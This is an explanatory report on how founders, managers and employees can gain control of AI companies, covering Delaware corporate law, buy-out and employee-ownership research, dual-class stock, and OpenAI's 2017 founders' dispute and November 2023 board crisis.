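# Transfer of Control in AI Companies to Founders, Managers and Employees

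## What does it mean for insiders to take control of a company?

The insiders of a company are its founders, managers and employees, as opposed to outside investors, trustees or the state. They take control when they gain the power to decide what the company does, which mostly means choosing its directors and approving or blocking major changes such as a sale. Owning a substantial share of the company is neither necessary nor sufficient for having that power.

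Most of the history among companies that build powerful AI comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later added a business beneath it. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, with a special share that gives its seven founders a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. The insiders did not buy either company, and both companies had a mission guardian, meaning a person or body with power to override investors for the sake of the company's stated purpose.

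The worry about insider control is insider capture, in which insiders use their control for ends other than the company's founding purpose. But insider control need not lead to capture, and founders with voting control can also refuse a profitable course that investors would otherwise force on them.

### Profits, votes and management

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but not the right to manage the company day to day. A company's charter, its founding legal document, can assign profits, votes and management to different parties. Delaware law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, as it does many large American companies.

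Shareholders elect the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, holders of a majority of the votes can also remove directors with or without cause, but they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Shareholders also vote on changes to the charter and on some major deals, but their power ends there. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which a shareholder with most of the votes could not appoint executives directly.

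The board of directors has the legal power to manage a company. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives. Only shareholders, not the board, can remove a director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* discusses a 2010 case in which the Delaware courts restated this rule.

A chief executive runs the business from day to day, and the board can normally dismiss them at any time. But they have more power than this suggests, because the board learns about the company largely from reports that managers prepare, and the staff work for the managers and may never meet a director. Delaware's statute partly accounts for this by allowing a person with a third of the votes to count as a controlling shareholder if those votes and their managerial authority together give them as much power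 as a majority of the votes would.

Shareholders elect directors, and directors choose the chief executive. A company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. At Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the listing, the founders' joint share carries 50.1% of the general votes, and a single share held by a trust elects most of the board. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are chief executive and president. The founders therefore have a modest claim on profits, a majority of the general votes, and the top management posts, but no right to choose most of the directors.

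A nonprofit parent holds votes in the business below it, as a shareholder would, but has no shareholders of its own. If it is a Delaware "nonstock" corporation, the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* lets its governing body rewrite its charter by majority vote, unless the charter gives members a say. Investors in the business cannot vote out the parent's directors. Often nobody else can either, so whether the parent keeps to its stated purpose depends on a handful of people and on the state officials who supervise charities.

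A trust can have a similar effect by holding one special share whose powers are out of proportion to its claim on profits. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company but can elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trust does not run daily operations (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, 2026).

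Becoming a public benefit corporation, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have, moves no votes at all. It changes what directors must weigh. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, they have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit that the charter names. The people affected cannot sue if the balance goes wrong. Only shareholders can, and only if they hold 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. (At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares.)

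In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors when control changes hands. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that these directors need not aim solely at the best price for shareholders. A board can therefore refuse a rich bidder it distrusts. It seems to follow that a board can also accept a cheaper offer from insiders, provided that the directors who decide are informed and have no stake in the deal.

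### Seven routes to control

Insiders can gain control in at least seven ways, which differ a good deal in whose agreement they need.

1. A purchase with borrowed money. In a management buy-out, managers and their backers buy the company from its shareholders, who give up control for cash. If the purchase takes the form of a merger, the board and the holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, and shareholders who voted against have to go along. Lenders must be willing too.

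2. An employee trust. Under an employee stock ownership plan, a US trust buys shares on behalf of the staff, often with borrowed money. The selling owners give up control and must agree to sell. At most private companies the trustee, whom the board appoints, casts the votes on routine matters such as the election of directors. Staff can thus own the whole company and choose none of its directors.

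3. New shares with extra votes. This is a form of recapitalisation, a change in a company's classes of shares or in who holds them. The other shareholders keep their claim on profits and give up voting power. The board has to propose the change to the charter and a majority of the outstanding votes has to approve it, along with a separate majority of any class whose existing rights it would harm.

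4. The restructuring of a parent body. A nonprofit parent gives up some of its votes, or its right to choose directors. Its own board must agree, and state attorneys general, who police charitable assets, may object. Delaware bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a public benefit corporation, so the parties have to rearrange shares and contracts instead.

5. Replacing the directors. The sitting directors lose their seats. Insiders who hold the relevant votes need nobody's consent, and insiders who lack them must persuade the directors to resign.

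6. A credible threat by staff to leave. The board gives way, and the law requires no vote of any kind. The threat works only if the staff are hard to replace and have somewhere to go. At OpenAI nearly 670 of 700 employees signed the letter to the board, according to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, and they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

7. A spin-out. A parent company sells or hands over a division to the people who run it. It gives up control of that part only, and its board must consent. A spin-out differs from a walk-out, in which people resign and start again elsewhere. Anthropic began as a walk-out: KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) describes its founders as a breakaway group from OpenAI. They needed no permission and took control of nothing that already existed.

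New shares can also take control away from insiders. Venture investors usually ask for seats on a start-up's board and for preferred shares, which carry special rights. Fan and Nguyen point out that if the company later runs short of money, new investors may insist on a recapitalisation that shrinks everyone else's holding and installs a board of their choosing. The July 2026 ruling arose from a financing of this sort rather than an ordinary acquisition. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was about to breach the terms of its loans when it accepted a rescue that would raise two of its lenders' share of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026).

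### A worked buy-out

Suppose the managers of a software company join with a private equity firm, which pools investors' money to buy whole companies, to buy theirs for $1 billion. They borrow $600 million, which the company itself will have to repay. The private equity firm puts in $380 million and the managers put in $20 million of their own. The managers contribute 5% of the equity (the part of the price that is not debt), but under the deal their final stake, in shares and options, entitles them to 16% of any gain.

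These proportions follow Kaplan and Strömberg's *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity* (2009), which reports that debt typically covered 60 to 90% of the price and that managers usually contributed a small fraction of the equity. In 43 American buy-outs between 1996 and 2004, the median management team received 16% of the upside. Buyers now borrow a smaller share of the price. In mid-sized deals in 2025, equity averaged a record 57.6% of the price, according to Corporate Finance Associates' *CFA Pulse* (2026).

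If the company's value then rises by half, to $1.5 billion, the lenders are still owed only $600 million (ignoring interest and repayments), so the equity grows from $400 million to $900 million. The managers get 16% of that $500 million gain, or $80 million, and recover their original $20 million. A 50% rise in the company's value has therefore multiplied their money by five. Debt also magnifies losses. A 40% fall in the company's value would wipe out the equity, including the managers' $20 million.

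Now suppose the managers had bought the same company for $900 million, with the same loan and the same $20 million of their own money.

| $ million | Price of 1,000 | Price of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 600 | 600 |
| Private equity firm's money | 380 | 280 |
| Managers' money | 20 | 20 |
| Later value of the company | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Equity after the debt | 900 | 900 |
| Gain on the equity put in | 500 | 600 |
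| Managers' 16% of the gain | 80 | 96 |

The discount costs the old shareholders $100 million and brings the managers $16 million. If the managers had owned 1% of the old shares, they would have lost $1 million as sellers, far less than they gained as buyers. Yet until the deal closes, the managers work for the sellers, and they know the company better than the sellers do.

Insiders can also influence the price they pay. *Predatory Management Buyouts*, a post by the law professor Iman Anabtawi on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the example of Dole, a food company that its chief executive, David Murdock, took private. Before the offer, Murdock and a colleague made false disclosures about cost savings and cancelled a plan to buy back shares. They later gave forecasts that were too low to the directors reviewing the bid. Rival bidders might not correct a low price, because *Deal Process Design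 in Management Buyouts* (Subramanian, 2016) lists several disadvantages they face, including the managers' better information and the managers' own value to the business. Because the insiders have a conflict of interest, Delaware courts may require them to prove that a deal was fair.

It is less clear how often managers exploit their position. UNSW BusinessThink's *Who profits most from management buyouts?* reports research by Jared Stanfield and two colleagues, who found evidence that managers time their buy-outs. Kaplan and Strömberg doubt that inside information explains much. After buy-outs in the 1980s, companies did worse than the buyers had publicly forecast, which would be surprising if managers had been hiding good news. Companies also showed no unusual gains after their board or shareholders rejected an offer that managers supported. But those studies are old, and Kaplan and Strömberg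 accept that private equity firms tend to pay less than listed companies do for similar targets.

The managers in the example have grown rich but have not obviously gained control. The private equity firm supplied 95% of the equity and would normally take most of the votes. One study that Kaplan and Strömberg cite found that a third of chief executives lost their jobs within 100 days of a large buy-out, and two-thirds within four years. Managers who also want control have to negotiate for more votes than their investment would normally give them.

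### Why insiders cannot buy the largest AI companies

Anthropic is too large for anyone to buy out with borrowed money. It listed at a value of roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares that it has promised but not yet issued (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*), and The Korea Times put its value at $2.01 trillion when trading began. The largest buy-out with borrowed money so far, of the video game company Electronic Arts, closed at $55 billion (Manfredi, 2026, *Electronic Arts Goes Private as $55 Billion Buyout Closes*), less than 4% of the lower figure for Anthropic.

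In the same proportions as the worked example, buyers would need $900 billion of debt and $600 billion of equity. Private credit funds, which now finance many buy-outs, lent $81.4 billion for them in 2025, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *2025 private credit growth driven by LBO comeback* (2026). The equity would use more than half of the private equity industry's unspent capital, which is $1.07 trillion according to Cherry Bekaert's *Private Equity Mid Year 2026 Report* (2026). The seven founders' holdings, worth about $139 billion at the listing price, would cover less than a tenth of the total debt and equity needed.

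Even willing lenders would want to see steady earnings. The median buy-out in 2025 cost 11.8 times the target's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, according to McKinsey's *Private equity*. KBBI reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating income, a roughly comparable measure, was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The company's listing value was more than 450 times that income, annualised. Interest on a $900 billion loan, at an assumed rate of 8%, would be $72 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

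Insiders can still buy a small AI company, or a division that a larger one wants to sell. At the largest AI companies they have to rely on votes and bargaining power, neither of which gets more expensive as the company grows. A special share may cost its holders almost nothing, but they need the agreement of the people whose votes will count for less. Investors who are eager enough will give it. Orders for Anthropic's shares came to nearly seven times the number on offer, although the prospectus had set out the founders' majority. A high valuation also strengthens a threat to leave, because the board and the investors have more to lose if the staff go.

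## What happens to ordinary companies when managers or employees take them over?

Nobody could afford to buy out the largest AI companies, but insiders have taken over many thousands of ordinary ones, and researchers have followed them for decades. On average, profits and productivity rise after buy-outs, and companies with employee owners do slightly better than others. Founder control looks good when a company lists its shares and worse as the company ages.

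### Four theories of insider control

The economist Michael Jensen thought the trouble with listed companies was that managers spend other people's money. A mature company often earns more cash than it can invest well. It ought to pay the surplus to its shareholders, but its managers may prefer to spend it on building a bigger company, and scattered shareholders are badly placed to stop them. In 1989, as ProMarket recounts, Jensen said that the public company had "outlived its usefulness in many sectors of the economy". He saw buy-outs as the solution, because the debt forces managers to pay the surplus to lenders, a large shareholding means managers lose their own money when the company wastes cash, and the buy-out firm monitors them from the board.

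The legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why lawyers so often own their firms while factory workers rarely do. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) divides the costs of ownership into those of bearing risk, controlling managers and making collective decisions. Employees can monitor their managers easily because they see them every day, but they are worse at bearing risk because they can lose their jobs and savings together if the company fails. Hansmann considers the cost of collective decisions decisive, an argument he set out at length in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). In *Employee Ownership of Firms*, Hansmann (1998) concludes that employee ownership is efficient in many settings, so long as the employees in control have very similar interests.

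Suppose a company belongs to its employees, 60 engineers and 40 support staff. A proposal would make each engineer $10,000 better off and each support worker $20,000 worse off. It passes by 60 votes to 40, although the employees as a group lose $200,000. Partners in a law firm have fewer such quarrels because they do similar work for similar pay. Outside investors have fewer still, since a higher share price benefits them all in proportion to their holdings.

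Founders raise a different problem because outsiders may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. A plan that takes ten years to pay off can look like a failure in year five, and investors with the votes might dismiss the founder then. Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that founders keep control to prevent this. Their "idiosyncratic vision" is any strategy that the founder believes will earn more than the market rate of return. On this view, founders want control to increase the company's value rather than their share of it, and if the plan works, every shareholder gains in proportion to their stake. Goshen and Hamdani accept that other shareholders need protection, but want the law to balance it against the founder's need for secure control.

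A founder can be sincere and still be wrong, which is a problem for the theory. The theory supports control for founders who expect to earn more than investors think they will. It barely applies to founders who want control so that they can turn down profits, which is part of the case for insider control at AI companies.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel object mainly to founder control that never ends. They discuss dual-class companies, where one class of shares, usually held by the founders, carries extra votes. The person best suited to run a company when it goes public may be a poor choice twenty years later. Their example was Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, amid litigation over his mental capacity. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, and extra votes let them do so without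 losing control.

Founders who sell shares have less reason to care about the company's value. Suppose a decision would cost the company $100 million but bring its founder $15 million in private benefits, such as a contract with another business the founder owns. A founder with 20% of the shares would lose $20 million on them and reject it. A founder with 10% would lose only $10 million and gain $5 million overall, while the other shareholders lost $90 million. Such a founder may also refuse to give up extra votes even when that would raise the company's value, since most of the increase would go to other people.

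This concern has become more pressing as founders have kept control with smaller stakes. Other founders learned from Google's 2004 listing that investors would accept a dual-class company whose founders were entitled to well under half of the profit, according to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). Anthropic's chief executive approached its listing with one of the smallest stakes of any founder in his position in recent decades, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

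### Do management buy-outs make companies better?

The classic test of Jensen's theory is Steven Kaplan's *The Effects of Management Buyouts on Operating Performance and Value* (1989). Kaplan followed 76 large management buy-outs of listed American companies, completed between 1980 and 1986. The ratio of operating income to sales rose by 10 to 20%, so a company that had earned 10 cents on each dollar of sales would now earn 11 or 12. The ratio of cash flow after capital spending to sales rose by roughly 40%. Some of that increase came from lower capital spending, which could mean that managers had stopped wasting money or that they were investing too little for the future.

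*The Effects of Leveraged Buyouts on Productivity* (Lichtenberg and Siegel, 1989) examined about 1,100 manufacturing plants that went through buy-outs between 1981 and 1986. Productivity grew faster at these plants than at others in the same industries, and it grew most after management buy-outs. Plants bought out by managers were also less likely to close.

Kaplan and Stein studied 124 large management buy-outs and found that over the 1980s prices rose and managers put in a smaller share of their own wealth. Many of the later deals defaulted. This fits Jensen's view that managers behave better when they have a lot to lose, although high prices and heavy debt would have caused trouble anyway.

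Later buy-outs earned high returns but improved companies' operating performance much less than Kaplan had found in earlier ones. Guo, Hotchkiss and Song (2008), in *Do Buyouts (Still) Create Value?*, collected 192 buy-outs of American listed companies from 1990 to 2006 and had accounts from after the deal for 94 of them. The median return to shareholders and lenders together was 78% above the market's when measured against the company's value just before the buy-out, and 36% above it when measured against the price the buyers paid. Operating performance only matched or slightly exceeded that of similar companies.

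Guo and colleagues found little sign that the extra return came from underpaying the old shareholders, because returns were not significantly related to the premium that buyers paid over the market price. Returns were higher where valuations had risen across the company's whole industry, which suggests good timing or luck. Tax savings on the debt are another possible source. They cost the public money, and Kaplan found that they accounted for an important part of the gains in the 1980s.

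Published accounts can mislead, because only some companies publish them after a buy-out and those that do may be unusual. *Private Equity, Jobs, and Productivity* avoids this problem by using census records. It compares 3,200 American companies bought out between 1980 and 2005, which had 150,000 workplaces between them, with similar companies that were not. Productivity rose after the buy-outs, mainly because the companies closed their less productive workplaces faster and opened more workplaces that were highly productive. The companies cut and created many jobs, with modest net losses.

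Strömberg and Thomann (2026) review the research in *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance* and conclude that buy-outs by private equity funds improve companies on average. Newer research using census data shows that productivity gains are larger when credit is tight, presumably because buyers then have to choose companies they can improve. Employment falls after buy-outs of listed companies and grows after buy-outs of private ones. Some of the listed companies that funds buy are cheap because other investment funds had to sell their shares. The return on a single deal can therefore come from both better management and a low purchase price.

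Jensen was wrong to expect private equity ownership to replace the listed company across much of the economy. Strömberg and Thomann estimate that private equity costs investors 7 to 10 percentage points a year more than listed shares, counting fees and the difficulty of selling. Only some companies can improve enough to cover this extra cost, and few can do so indefinitely. The median fund sells its companies after about six years.

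It is also unclear how much of this is evidence for insider control. A typical board under private equity has three people from the fund, one or two managers, and two or three outsiders, and the chief executive holds 5.5% of the equity on average. The results are therefore weaker evidence about managers who answer to nobody. Guo and colleagues found larger gains in cash flow where the fund had replaced the chief executive at or soon after the buy-out, which is hard to explain if the gains came from giving the existing managers a stake. They also found worse performance where the buy-out firms held a larger share of the board seats, so closer supervision doesn't fully explain the gains either.

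### Do employee-owned companies do better?

Employee ownership seems to improve firm performance slightly. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) pooled 102 samples covering 56,984 firms and found a very small correlation of 0.04 between the two. If half of all firms had employee ownership and half of all firms performed well, this correlation would mean that 52% of the employee-owned firms performed well, against 48% of the others.

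The effect was similar in listed and private firms, and in large and small ones. It was stronger outside the United States and in more recent studies. But the pooled studies cover many kinds of share and option plans, and a few stock options don't give an employee control of a company. O'Boyle and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis of 43 studies that found stronger correlations in firms that workers owned and controlled than in firms that only gave workers a share or a voice.

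Employee-owned companies' survival record is more impressive than their performance. According to IZA World of Labor's *Does employee ownership improve performance?*, American listed companies with employee ownership were about 20% more likely than closely matched companies to survive over 12 years. Private companies with employee ownership plans were half as likely as comparable ones to go bankrupt or close. They also cut fewer jobs in the past two recessions. Their productivity advantage shrank in recessions, perhaps because they kept employees on when there was less work.

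In a survey of more than 40,000 workers, those with company stock or other group rewards were more likely to say that they would act if they saw a colleague slacking, for example by talking to the colleague or a supervisor. This is some evidence against the objection that employees have little reason to work harder when they share the rewards with thousands of colleagues. Workers were most likely to say they would act where the company also offered training, job security and a say in how to do the work. Those who got shares without any of these could be less satisfied than workers without shares, and more eager to leave.

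It is hard to show that employee ownership causes any of this, because healthy companies may be more likely to adopt it. NCEO, an American body that studies and promotes employee ownership, acknowledges this problem and recommends tracking companies before and after adoption and comparing them with similar companies. IZA World of Labor describes several such studies that still show a benefit. It also describes laboratory experiments in which people randomly assigned to employee-owned "firms" were more productive, but nobody has yet run a proper field experiment.

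Newer research broadly agrees with the earlier findings. NCEO lists a study in which companies that adopted an employee stock ownership plan between 2010 and 2015, while keeping group performance pay, saw labour productivity grow by about 13% over the period. That effect is large, but it can't be attributed to the ownership plan alone because the companies combined the two schemes. *The Role of Employee Ownership, Financial Participation, and Decision-Making* (Del Sordo, 2024) reviews five decades of research and describes the effects on performance as slightly positive, often marginal, and dependent on the company and the country.

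### The United Airlines buy-out

Averages don't show the quarrels that Hansmann worried about, which United Airlines had on a large scale. In July 1994 its pilots, machinists and salaried staff accepted lower pay and looser work rules, worth nearly $5 billion over about six years, in exchange for 55% of the airline's parent company, held through employee stock ownership plans. The flight attendants' union rejected the concessions and stayed out, so much of the cabin crew worked for a company that their colleagues mostly owned.

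United's employees owned most of the airline but filled only three of the twelve seats on its board, one each for the pilots' union, the machinists' union and the salaried staff. The unions still had a good deal of informal power, including over the choice of chief executive. For a few years the airline did well and its share price rose.

The employees' interests as owners then conflicted with their interests as staff. The pilots had received nearly half of the employees' shares, or about a quarter of the company. An extra dollar of pay therefore gave them a dollar as employees and cost them about 25 cents as shareholders. When their concessions ended in 2000, they tried to recover the lost pay. Many refused to work overtime that summer, and United cancelled thousands of flights. The pilots won raises of more than 20%, and the machinists pressed for large raises too.

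United lost heavily after the attacks of September 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, which made the employees' shares nearly worthless. Employee ownership does not fully explain the bankruptcy, since US Airways, where employees did not own a majority, had filed four months earlier. But ownership had not given United's staff a common interest, and the high costs agreed in 2000 left the airline weaker when the slump came. The machinists and pilots lost both savings and pay in the same crisis, which is the risk of investing in one's employer.

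An AI company's staff may be more alike than an airline's, since researchers and engineers do similar work and many hold shares or options. They could still disagree about whether to sell their shares or how much risk to take. Hansmann's argument also concerns only how well employees can agree among themselves, and employees who agree might still choose something bad for everyone else.

### Does founder control get worse with age?

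Studies of dual-class companies give some support to both sides of the argument about founders. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at listing, but that advantage faded within six to nine years and then became a discount. So investors may be right to back a founder's vision early on, as Goshen and Hamdani would expect, and Bebchuk and Kastiel may be right about the later years.

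In *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern that extended beyond share prices. Young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as others, but as they matured they fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labour productivity.

In *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies whose special votes would last forever with those that had a sunset clause, which ends special votes after a set time or event. The two groups had similar valuations soon after listing, but seven or more years later, the companies with perpetual control traded at a substantial discount to the others.

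The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, cites this research in support of a sunset clause of seven years or less. The evidence suggests that control should not be permanent, but not that seven years is the right limit. The companies were also not assigned their voting rules at random, so founders who accept a sunset clause may differ from those who refuse one. Some of the best companies may drop their special votes early, leaving weaker ones in the older group. A discount also shows only what the shares are worth to investors, who might pay less for a founder with a costly but worthwhile purpose.

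### Who else bears the cost?

Profits and share prices reflect harm to outsiders only when somebody makes the company pay for it. A company that pollutes a river without paying for the damage can look more productive than a cleaner rival. Harmful companies can also last a long time, so survival is no better as a measure.

Fewer studies look directly at the effects on customers and the public, and these concern private equity funds more than insiders. Strömberg and Thomann report that restaurants improve their operations and sell more after buy-outs. For-profit colleges under private equity charge more, have worse educational results and leave their students with more debt. Nursing homes under private equity have higher death rates on average. In hospitals, administrative costs and patient satisfaction both fall.

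The difference seems to depend on how easily customers can judge quality and how well regulators do their job. Diners can tell when a meal is bad and go elsewhere, but families choosing a nursing home know much less about what they will get. Nursing homes owned by private equity hired more nurses and improved their care in competitive markets where the public could see official quality ratings. Oil and gas companies reduced their pollution after buy-outs, but this effect disappeared once regulators removed the incentives to pollute less.

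Developers of powerful AI are more like nursing homes than restaurants, because few customers can check whether a model is safe, and many of the people it might harm are not customers. The studies of buy-outs, employee ownership and founder control provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. A company that ran a 1% risk of a catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for a decade, and it would look like a success in most of these data.

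## How did OpenAI's staff and chief executive prevail over its board?

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. Its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

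### The founders' quarrel over control in 2017

The founders had disagreed about control long before then. By 2017, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power. That summer Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, who also ran Tesla and SpaceX, agreed that the next step was a for-profit company.

Musk wanted to be chief executive of an OpenAI for-profit company and to own more than half of it. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he proposed to appoint four directors, with three more seats for the other founders. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 he would have a quarter of the seats. But he also proposed that nobody could join the board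 unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have prevented his control from shrinking.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms. Then, on 20 September 2017, they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", in which they warned Musk that his terms gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want such control, but they feared that he would keep it anyway as the company got closer to AGI. They thought it a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

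They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They also admitted that they had failed to press Musk on control because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years.

Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they expected a company on track to AGI to matter far more than any individual in it. The events of 2023 suggest that Musk was right, at least about a large group leaving together.

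Musk ended the talks the same day and left OpenAI's board in 2018. He later sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and at the 2026 trial the two sides gave different accounts of the events of 2017. According to California Insider, Altman testified that Musk once suggested taking 90% of the shares, and Musk replied that he had proposed an initial majority that would shrink as others invested. Altman also said that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection probably favours its side, although it includes "Honest Thoughts", which is unflattering to Altman.

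In 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit company and put it under the nonprofit's board, so that no founder had the kind of control Musk had asked for.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the website Quora), the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The last three were independent and owned no shares in OpenAI. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to the business but had nobody on the board, and neither investors nor staff could vote the directors out.

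On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023) stated that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Altman later testified that he had called this a terrible way to carry out the decision and warned the directors that a blog post would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop it, according to the journalist Elizabeth Lopatto, who reported from the trial. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit the same day.

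Over the weekend investors and staff pressed for Altman's return. The directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup", according to McCauley's testimony in The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors also looked for new leaders outside the company. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that they met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said in a deposition that he was very unhappy about the idea but that the other directors were more supportive. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

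On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices, but the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft committed that day to hiring Altman, Brockman and any employees who chose to join them (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

In the staff letter, which appeared on Monday, the signatories told the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint new independent directors and resign, and said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. About 500 people signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and The Irish Times put the total at 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. Fan and Nguyen's figure of nearly 670 out of 700 seems to come from earlier in the day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted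 that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

Sutskever signed too, after publicly regretting his part in the dismissal. Three of the four remaining directors still opposed reinstatement. They kept all their legal power, and at first they were willing to test whether the staff would really quit.

The board gave way late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned as chief executive and president, and the new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo stayed, and Will Hurd, whom the letter had proposed as a director alongside Taylor, did not get a seat. Altman and Brockman did not get seats either, although Altman rejoined the board later.

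Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Her team, which studied the risks of AGI, learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve it.

### What did the directors have against Altman?

The directors said little at the time, but several later explained themselves in Musk's lawsuit. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers. She had joined the board believing that its structure could withstand pressure from investors. But that structure worked only if managers kept the directors informed, and she had come to doubt what Altman told them. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

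Their main complaint, then, was that they could not oversee a chief executive whose word they doubted. The danger of any particular AI model seems to have mattered less, though Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one.

Some of the evidence came from Altman's deputies. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

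These accounts support one another less than they seem to. Sutskever said in his deposition that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked its claims with several of the people it named. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Still, the memo predates Musk's lawsuit, and McCauley and Toner described problems they had experienced as directors. The board seems to have had serious grounds for concern but to have investigated them poorly.

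### Why was the board's legal power not enough?

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anybody work for his successor. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for hardware and money, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would back Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Some other investors were considering legal action, and customers were already approaching OpenAI's rivals.

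Microsoft's offer strengthened the employees' threat to quit. An employee who resigns alone loses a job and changes nothing, so each usually waits for the others to go first. Here everyone could move to Microsoft and keep working with the same colleagues. Signing also carried little risk, since nobody had to resign unless the board held out. As the list grew, refusing probably became more awkward than signing. The share of employees who would have quit may therefore have been a good deal lower than the 97% who signed.

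According to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026), Nadella testified that his offer was meant to keep OpenAI from collapsing and taking Microsoft's investment with it. Musk alleges that Microsoft helped to engineer a coup. In either case, Microsoft influenced the outcome without a vote on the board.

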